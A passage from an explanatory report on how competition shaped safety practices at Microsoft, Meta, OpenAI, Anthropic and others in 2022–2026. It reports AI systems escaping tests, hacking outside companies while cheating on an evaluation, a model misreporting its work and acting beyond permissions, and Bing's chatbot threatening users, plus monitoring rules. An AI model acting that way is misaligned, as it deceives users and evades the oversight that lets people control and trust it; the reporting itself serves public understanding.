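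But the team's independence had not given it much power. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that entering just an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft did not do this before launching the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. On the employees' account, the team could give warnings but had no veto, so Microsoft lost only a source of warnings when it closed the team.

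### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. It had planned the event for late February but moved it forward to counter Google's Bard, according to a report from The Verge that TechYes reproduces. In an interview quoted by The Decoder, Nadella said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance".

The chatbot had been through a good deal of review. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Microsoft and OpenAI began doing this in the late summer of 2022 to GPT-4, the unreleased model behind the chatbot, with no extra safeguards in place. Specialists then ran several more rounds on Bing itself. Microsoft also built a way of measuring harmful answers in bulk, which by April 2023 worked like this:

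1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong.
2. A program used the templates to play the part of a user and talk to Bing.
3. GPT-4 labelled the conversations as harmful or not, following guidelines adapted from those that human experts use.
4. Staff refined the guidelines until the model's labels largely agreed with people's.
5. Microsoft turned the labels into a score for how well Bing avoided harmful content.

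A test like this counts the problems its designers thought of well, but Bing's users soon found others. The chatbot told someone asking about a film released in December 2022 that the date was February 2022, and demanded an apology when corrected, according to *Bing Unbound*. It told another user to leave his wife, and it threatened people who had tweeted about probing its secrets.

Microsoft capped the number of exchanges in a chat after learning during the preview that very long sessions could make the chatbot stray from its intended tone. The chatbot also began declining to continue some conversations. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told GBH (2023) that Microsoft's approach was clearly "not a responsible way to release a product" that would reach so many people. But Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," as quoted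 in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

Mehdi's argument had some merit, because Microsoft had opened the chatbot only to people on a waiting list, and the company found and limited the fault within weeks. Two more weeks of the same internal tests might have changed little. But people outside the lab had already complained during a trial in India in 2022. The chatbot told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer-service representative on the forum did not seem to know what the users were talking about.

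Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found these posts after Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, had tweeted that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, so the complaints may not have concerned the version it launched. Even so, a company that tests a product outside the lab needs someone to read what the testers write. In Reason's terms, Microsoft's staff had a reporting channel, but nobody with authority over the launch received the reports.

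OpenAI had warned Microsoft that launching too early with an unreleased GPT-4 was risky and that making the strange answers rarer might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by TechYes. This time the outsider was asking the established company to slow down. The warning may have been sincere, but OpenAI also sold a competing chatbot.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a formal body for such disagreements, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them, and used them to review GPT-4. In a 2024 New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that such protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down. He gave the example of a new version of Bing, which some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4 and which Microsoft tested in India in 2022 before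 the board had approved it.

Microsoft denied it, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. The company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

OpenAI's directors were poorly informed about the safety board's decisions. In the winter of 2022 Sam Altman told them it had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The safety board was formally in place and had the right people on it, so a headcount would have been reassuring, but Microsoft bypassed it in the same year that it moved most of its ethics and society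 team.

### Microsoft's reviews after Bing

Microsoft's formal process has become stronger since then. In 2023 it wrote specific requirements for generative AI, including a risk assessment before release. Experts from outside the product team now red-team the applications it considers high-risk, which is close to what the IAEA group wanted from a nuclear plant. Each major division also has a corporate vice president who is accountable for responsible AI, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). These executives are more senior than the team of seven designers and philosophers was, but they also have products to launch.

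Microsoft's 2024 transparency report listed staff growth among its main points. The main points of the 2025 and 2026 reports cover tools, policies and reviews, and give no headcount. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. It also records more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, such as systems that affect someone's access to healthcare. That is nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 sensitive-use reviews Microsoft has handled since 2019.

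Like Google's count, the total does not measure how many launches the reviewers delayed. Microsoft has also automated part of the sorting. Employees answer a small set of factual questions about their product, and software assigns the requirements that fit the product's level of risk. This saves experts from spending time on trivial features, but a team that misjudges its product when answering may never meet an expert. Microsoft says it added quality checks for this reason.

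Microsoft also changed its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, according to the 2026 report. Whether employees trust the policy would be better evidence about norms than any of the totals.

### Meta

Meta went further in both dispersing its specialists and automating its reviews. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team, sending most members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. If they all did, the number of people doing that work would not have changed, but they now reported to managers whose main job was to build products that could compete with ChatGPT.

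In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of risks to privacy and society. Previously, human reviewers had to approve new features. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated problems. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

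Meta's plan could improve safety, but only if Meta keeps its reviewers and the software recognises the dangerous features. If a hundred reviewers who had been handling 1,000 features were left with the 100 most dangerous, each feature could get ten times as much attention. But a company that wants to launch faster can easily cut reviewers, and it will have trouble checking whether the software misses dangerous features.

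Human approval had not been a reliable safeguard either. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages, allowed them to engage children in conversations that were "romantic or sensual". Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

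Stone's reply is hard to reconcile with the approvals, unless the people who signed had not read the document closely. Either way, Meta had senior staff and a formal sign-off process, and those staff still approved a rule that most parents would have quickly rejected. It is not clear that more reviewers would have helped, because the existing ones either considered the rule acceptable or did not think they were expected to look closely.

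### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI was the outsider in 2022, but ChatGPT soon gave it an established business. In July 2023 the company announced the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Safety researchers who study large models can do little without it.

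Six sources told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never got close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the promised amount. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

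According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If that is a share of the same total, the team received at most a tenth of what was promised on the first reading and less than half on the second. It would satisfy the third reading, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, long before the fourth year. The promise was so vague that OpenAI could almost never break it on any given day, which made it a poor safeguard.

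Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. At least six other safety researchers had left the company in the preceding months, including Kokotajlo, who said he had gradually lost trust that its leaders would handle powerful AI responsibly.

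Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about controlling later ones. The company said it was moving the researchers into its main research division so that they would not be isolated. Holmes, in The Information, was sceptical because the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power.

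Altman and Brockman's preference for testing is defensible, since researchers can learn more from a real model than from speculation about a future one. But that preference doesn't explain why OpenAI had turned down the team's requests. The team had also run experiments, including one published in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a shortage of chips limited its work on more ambitious ideas.

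Competition is only one possible reason for the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said that it became worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and, after a staff revolt, took him back. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. On this account, an internal power struggle was the main cause. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning, which fits better with the explanation that OpenAI had promised more than it wanted to give. ChatGPT's popularity may have contributed in either case, because running it for millions of people takes the same kind of chips.

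Outsiders knew little of this at the time, partly because departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from acknowledging that the agreements existed. After Vox reported the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. But the threat could have kept former staff quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, so their silence before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had been content.

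OpenAI reorganised its safety staff again that October. It redeployed the team working on preparing for highly capable AI when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work went to the new chief economist and that Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going. As with the Superalignment team, even if OpenAI kept every remaining employee, it lost a group with its own leader, budget and research questions.

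### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

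The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

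Both sides could be partly right. AI companies do have secrets worth protecting, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle which description fits better without seeing what the researchers sent. Either way, if colleagues who deal with evaluators can't tell which conversations will get them into trouble, they don't have what Reason called a just culture, and the cautious ones will say less.

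Three dismissals would barely change OpenAI's staffing figures, and the company could replace all three people within months. The evaluators would notice the effect sooner, because they rely on employees to tell them what a model did in tests they did not observe.

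## Testing time and written safety commitments at AI companies, 2023–2026

Evaluators outside an AI company rely on its written promises as well as on its employees. Companies made the most important promises in the eighteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The publicity that led Google to shorten its review of Bard also got governments' attention, so it probably weakened some safety processes and helped create others.

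In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies promised at the White House to publish a report on every major model they released that was more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were to describe tests for dangerous abilities, the model's limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of red teaming (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

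At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It agreed to be open about how it evaluated safety and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in those evaluations. Signatories could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

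### How a frontier safety framework works

Companies also began writing frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework that December. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped to start a "race to the top" and credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but the dates fit its account, which suggests that competition can spread a safety process as well as weaken one.

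OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, shows how such a policy works. For biological and chemical weapons, it has three parts:

1. *A capability threshold.* A model reaches the "High" level if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat.
2. *A test.* Automated tests measure how much the model can help at each stage of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. Reviewers can then ask for slower work by human experts, including laboratory studies.
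3. *A required safeguard.* OpenAI may not release a High model until its protections, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring users, have reduced the risk enough.

The framework also has a "Critical" level, which a model reaches if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the framework can stop training as well as a launch. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's top management can reject its recommendations, but a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

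The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles smaller harms, such as a chatbot's effect on one vulnerable user, through its other policies.

Thresholds have proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests isn't good evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In doubtful cases Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which it first did in May 2025, though a less careful company could use the same doubt as a reason to wait.

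### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless". Some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

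Safety reports were also arriving late:

| Model or product | Released | Time for safety tests | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | At release |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | Not disclosed | Weeks after release |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Not disclosed | Still missing on 9 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Mid-April 2025 | Not disclosed | None at release |
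| OpenAI's newest models, as of April 2025 | Various | Days, sometimes under a week | Not specified |

Testing time fell by more than 95%, from six months to less than a week, but testing may not have become that much less thorough. A model that closely resembles its predecessor needs fewer new tests, and automation makes many tests faster. OpenAI said in its framework that new methods let it improve models with less training, so it was releasing them more often. It therefore needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests were measuring the right things. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

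Shortening the test period loses nothing if a computer can do in an hour what used to take a team a week. But automation can't speed up laboratory studies in the same way, and a shorter period leaves people less time to notice problems nobody designed a test for. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that a model needs no further study if it scores below preset levels on the automated tests, so an expert might never examine it. The questionnaires that Microsoft and Meta use to sort their products have the same weakness.

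Automation also doesn't address a complaint from former OpenAI employees that the company tested earlier "checkpoints", versions saved during training, instead of the models it released. Outsource Accelerator quotes one of them calling this "bad practice". Testing a checkpoint lets evaluators start earlier, but the results apply to the final model only to the extent that the two are similar.

Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that more safety information was "forthcoming". It had first said so on 2 April, and a week later it still had not published a report. If Google did the tests, its managers had the results, but outsiders could not tell whether it had been careful and was slow to publish or had done too little testing. Google also did not answer when asked whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government's AI institute,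 although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-4.1, saying that it did not need a report because it was not a frontier model. This excuse had some basis, since the White House promise covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. But a company decides which of its own models count as frontier models, so it can easily use this excuse to avoid publishing a report.

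### DeepSeek and the "code red"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. DeepSeek was not established in the chatbot business outside China, but within about a week R1's success had reduced the market value of American technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars. R1 was a second publicity shock from an outsider, and OpenAI was now one of the incumbents. Sam Altman called the model impressive and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

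The incumbents then appeared to become less cautious. OpenAI released Deep Research within two weeks and published its safety report weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety report, and Meta soon published one for its Llama 4 models that critics found short and lacking in detail. The report that OpenAI had shortened its tests came in April.

Even so, none of these changes can be firmly attributed to R1. Donald Trump took office the day DeepSeek released it, and his administration soon rescinded President Biden's order on AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that policies promoting growth should come before safety. Companies thus had less to fear from breaking their promises to the previous administration, regardless of competition. OpenAI's new training methods had also begun to speed up its releases before R1 appeared. And the Financial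 Times compared testing times in 2025 with those in 2023, so OpenAI may have made its cuts long before R1's release.

A better test would compare the number of days OpenAI allowed to test similar models in late 2024 and in February 2025, but the company has not published those figures. Altman's statement is good evidence that DeepSeek affected OpenAI's release dates, but the evidence that it affected safety testing is only circumstantial.

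OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is a comparison case because OpenAI was responding to Google, a familiar rival. Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3 across many of its products at once. According to Goldman, Altman promised in his memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and said it already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. The model must already have been largely finished by then, so the code red could have hurried its final checks but not much of its development.

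In his memo, as Goldman describes it, Altman did not mention lowering a safety standard. When Google responded to ChatGPT, by contrast, an executive was recorded accepting lower fairness scores, and a presentation included a plan to "recalibrate" risk. This contrast slightly supports the idea that outsiders cause more damage than familiar rivals. But OpenAI had already shortened its tests by late 2025, so it had less left to cut. It may also have had fewer leaks.

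DeepSeek later became more open about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the company had commissioned an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Tencent, another Chinese company, had published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests. Thorbecke contrasts these with an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found safety reports from the developer for only 3.6% of them. Chinese officials had announced plans for AI legislation, so these companies were probably responding to their own government as well as to the debate abroad.

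### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI added up what it would do if a rival developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only under these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
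- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that a safeguard does little good once people can switch to a product without it. If anyone can download a model that helps hackers break into networks, strict limits on an equally capable OpenAI model prevent few attacks and mostly inconvenience legitimate users, including people defending those networks.

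Critics thought the clause would encourage a race to the bottom. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, as saying the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

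OpenAI's conditions partly address this objection. If two companies followed the same clause, neither could keep lowering its standards by pointing to the other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. The conditions protect less against a third company with no framework. If that company released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI and its rivals could all lower their standards toward that company's, provided they judged that the overall risk would hardly change. OpenAI would also struggle to confirm what a rival had done if the rival's safety report was late or missing.

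Other changes in the same update divided experts. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but now it would release a "high" risk model with adequate safeguards. It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and planned to handle that risk by setting rules for users and monitoring how they used its models. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI found the change in testing reasonable because persuasion is difficult to test for in advance.

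Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular use. But he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. Several other experts praised its clearer risk categories.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping one of its safety promises. It had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

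In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argued that the risk of a catastrophe depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others kept going, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

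In place of the old promise, the policy ties Anthropic's conduct to its competitors' in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
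| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In this part of the policy, Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that situation. It also has to judge for itself how big its lead is and how safe its competitors are, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

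Still, the argument is stronger for catastrophic risks from AI than it would have been for cars. GM's camera protected people in a Cadillac whatever Tesla put in its cars. A biological weapon that someone made with a careless company's model could kill Anthropic's customers too, so Anthropic cannot protect them just by pausing. The argument does not extend to smaller harms, such as bad medical advice, because a company can protect its users from those on its own.

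Anthropic also gave reasons besides competition for the change. It said that its old thresholds were ambiguous, that Congress and the White House had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest security measures. It cited the research organisation RAND's view that defending models against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

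*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy think tank GovAI, described an initial reaction that was "rather negative", but pointed out that Anthropic was not lowering any existing safeguard and had added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thought it more honest to drop them openly than to break them silently later. That is a fair defence of how Anthropic made the change, but it does not justify the change itself. An unconditional promise is most useful when a company is tempted to break it, and the new policy removes the promise when a careless rival would create that temptation.

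### The pauses at OpenAI

A few months later, events showed that companies could delay despite competition. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation and that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, which also ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at launch would not have prevented them.

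On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause applied to the latest models OpenAI intended to release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety.

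OpenAI said it slowed down mainly because of the Hugging Face hack and because it determined on 7 August, from preliminary evidence, that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The framework seems to have mattered, because OpenAI had already committed in it to halting development at that level.

However, OpenAI continued some training and tests of Astra that met its stricter security requirements. The framework allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It also requires those safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently, and OpenAI judged whether both conditions were met. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach and still planned to revise the framework.

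The new monitoring rules are easier to assess. OpenAI aims to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying behaviour by a model. For the most serious alerts, the teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue, whereas at Cruise, staff who wanted to ground the fleet had to show that the data justified it.

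The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training again, so the monitoring may have come too late or been too limited.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had got worse in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

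This is strong evidence of a working safety process, because the company stopped a launch over test results even though it had a date in mind and a more capable product to sell. It is better evidence than GM's delay of Super Cruise, because Jain named the faults and the tests that revealed them, while GM itself was the main source for its own delay. OpenAI also publicly confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

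The delay was short, though. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter. The company had skipped one version, and customers could keep using its earlier models.

### Calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond what people could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development.

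The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They help set the pace, so their description of the pressure is valuable evidence. It is also convenient for them, because it makes other people seem responsible for how fast their companies work. The statement did not commit any signatory to slowing down.

In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes Amodei's plan, which ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release. A still harder one would limit how fast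 AI could improve itself, and the hardest would slow or pause AI development overall.

Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with desks, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Less than a month later, OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute that involved contact with an outside evaluator. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution noted that such access would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they made firm public commitments.

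Amodei wanted leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits, with a waiver from the antitrust laws that restrict deals between competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, objected that a few powerful companies would write the rules for everyone else. Gomez has an interest in the outcome, but the problem is real, because an agreement that makes it safe for the leaders to slow down could also protect them from the next outsider.

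### Why OpenAI could afford to wait

Companies still faced pressure to move quickly. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars, and that Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years. Trump insisted that he would not slow AI down. But OpenAI said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety work, which may have eased the pressure from investors a little.

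Rivals had not agreed to wait either. OpenAI's August pause came after the employees' statement but before the chief executives' calls in September. None of the published proposals was a binding agreement. The public mood may have made delay easier to defend, but it did not guarantee that competitors would delay too.

The nature of the danger probably mattered more. Bard's reviewers had warned about harm that might happen, whereas OpenAI's models had already broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI could also compare GPT-6.1 Astra directly with its predecessor and see that the newer model was less honest. A model that misleads users and exceeds its permissions is also a worse product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to be cautious.

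OpenAI's market position also helped. In March 2023 Google had no chatbot open to the public, so people kept using ChatGPT for every week that Google delayed. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it already had hundreds of millions of users and other models to offer them, so it risked only part of its lead. Like GM when it delayed Super Cruise, OpenAI could wait without giving up its existing business.

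A model that a company withholds from customers can still be dangerous inside the company, which may give it access to its own computers. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that AI companies often ran their most powerful models internally with safeguards switched off, and that their published tests might not reflect how they used those models.

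## Whether the shock causes the change: models, experiments and other industries

Google shortened its review of Bard within months of ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI brought releases forward after DeepSeek's. The order of events fits the idea that an outsider's publicity makes established firms less careful, but it also fits at least four other explanations.

### The rival explanations

The firm may have been careless before the shock. GM's engineers, for example, were ignoring a deadly ignition switch before Tesla had sold a car. Researchers can check for this by looking at the firm's earlier behaviour, but a unit created from nothing in response to the shock, such as Uber's self-driving unit, has no earlier record. The best substitute is the parent company's record in its other businesses.

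New technology also tends to fail at first, whoever builds it. Tesla's own cars caught fire, and Waymo has had to recall its software repeatedly, although it had no rival to catch up with. To separate the effects of haste and inexperience, we would need to compare two programmes that use the same technology, only one of which was rushed. GM's Bolt nearly allows this comparison. Hyundai bought batteries from the same maker and also had fires, which makes GM's schedule a less likely cause.

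Layoffs can have causes other than a publicity shock. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen steeply that year. Cuts to safety staff suggest a change in priorities only if they were proportionally larger than cuts to other staff.

Finally, any close competitor, not just an outsider, might harm safety in the same way. Google, Tesla and OpenAI were all outsiders in the industries they disrupted, so their cases alone can't show whether being an outsider matters. Laboratory experiments, models of technology races and evidence from other industries can help, because they show what competition does when no competitor is an outsider.

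### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that later researchers have often extended. They designed it for AI but thought it applied to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It has five variables:

- *Capability (c)* is a team's skill at building the technology. Each team gets a random value between 0 and µ.
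- *The importance of capability (µ)* is the top of that range. When µ is high, skill matters a lot, and a team gains little by taking risks.
- *Safety (s)* is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *Enmity (e)* is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).
- *The number of teams* is n.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. In the Nash equilibrium, each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

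Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. The risk depends on what the teams know:

1. *Neither team knows any capability, even its own.* Both choose a safety level of µ/(*en*), which is 2/2, or 1. The stronger team wins with full precautions, and there is no risk of disaster.
2. *Each team knows only its own capability.* Each chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is half its capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25%.
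3. *Both teams know both capabilities.* The leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, which is 0.2. The risk is 80%.

In the last case, the weaker team can score 1.3 by dropping all its precautions. It has nothing to lose by doing so, because at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The leader must keep its score at 1.3 to stay ahead, which leaves only 0.2 for safety.

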